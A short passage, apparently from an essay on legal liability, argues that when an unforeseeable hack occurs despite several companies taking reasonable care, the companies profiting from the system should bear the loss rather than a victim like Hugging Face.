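Even with these duties, four companies could all take reasonable care and still produce a hack that none of them could have foreseen. Nobody would then deserve blame, but someone would still have to bear the loss. There is a good argument for making the companies that profit from the system pay, because they can insure against the risk and spread its cost, while a victim like Hugging Face may have had no part in the decision to run the system.
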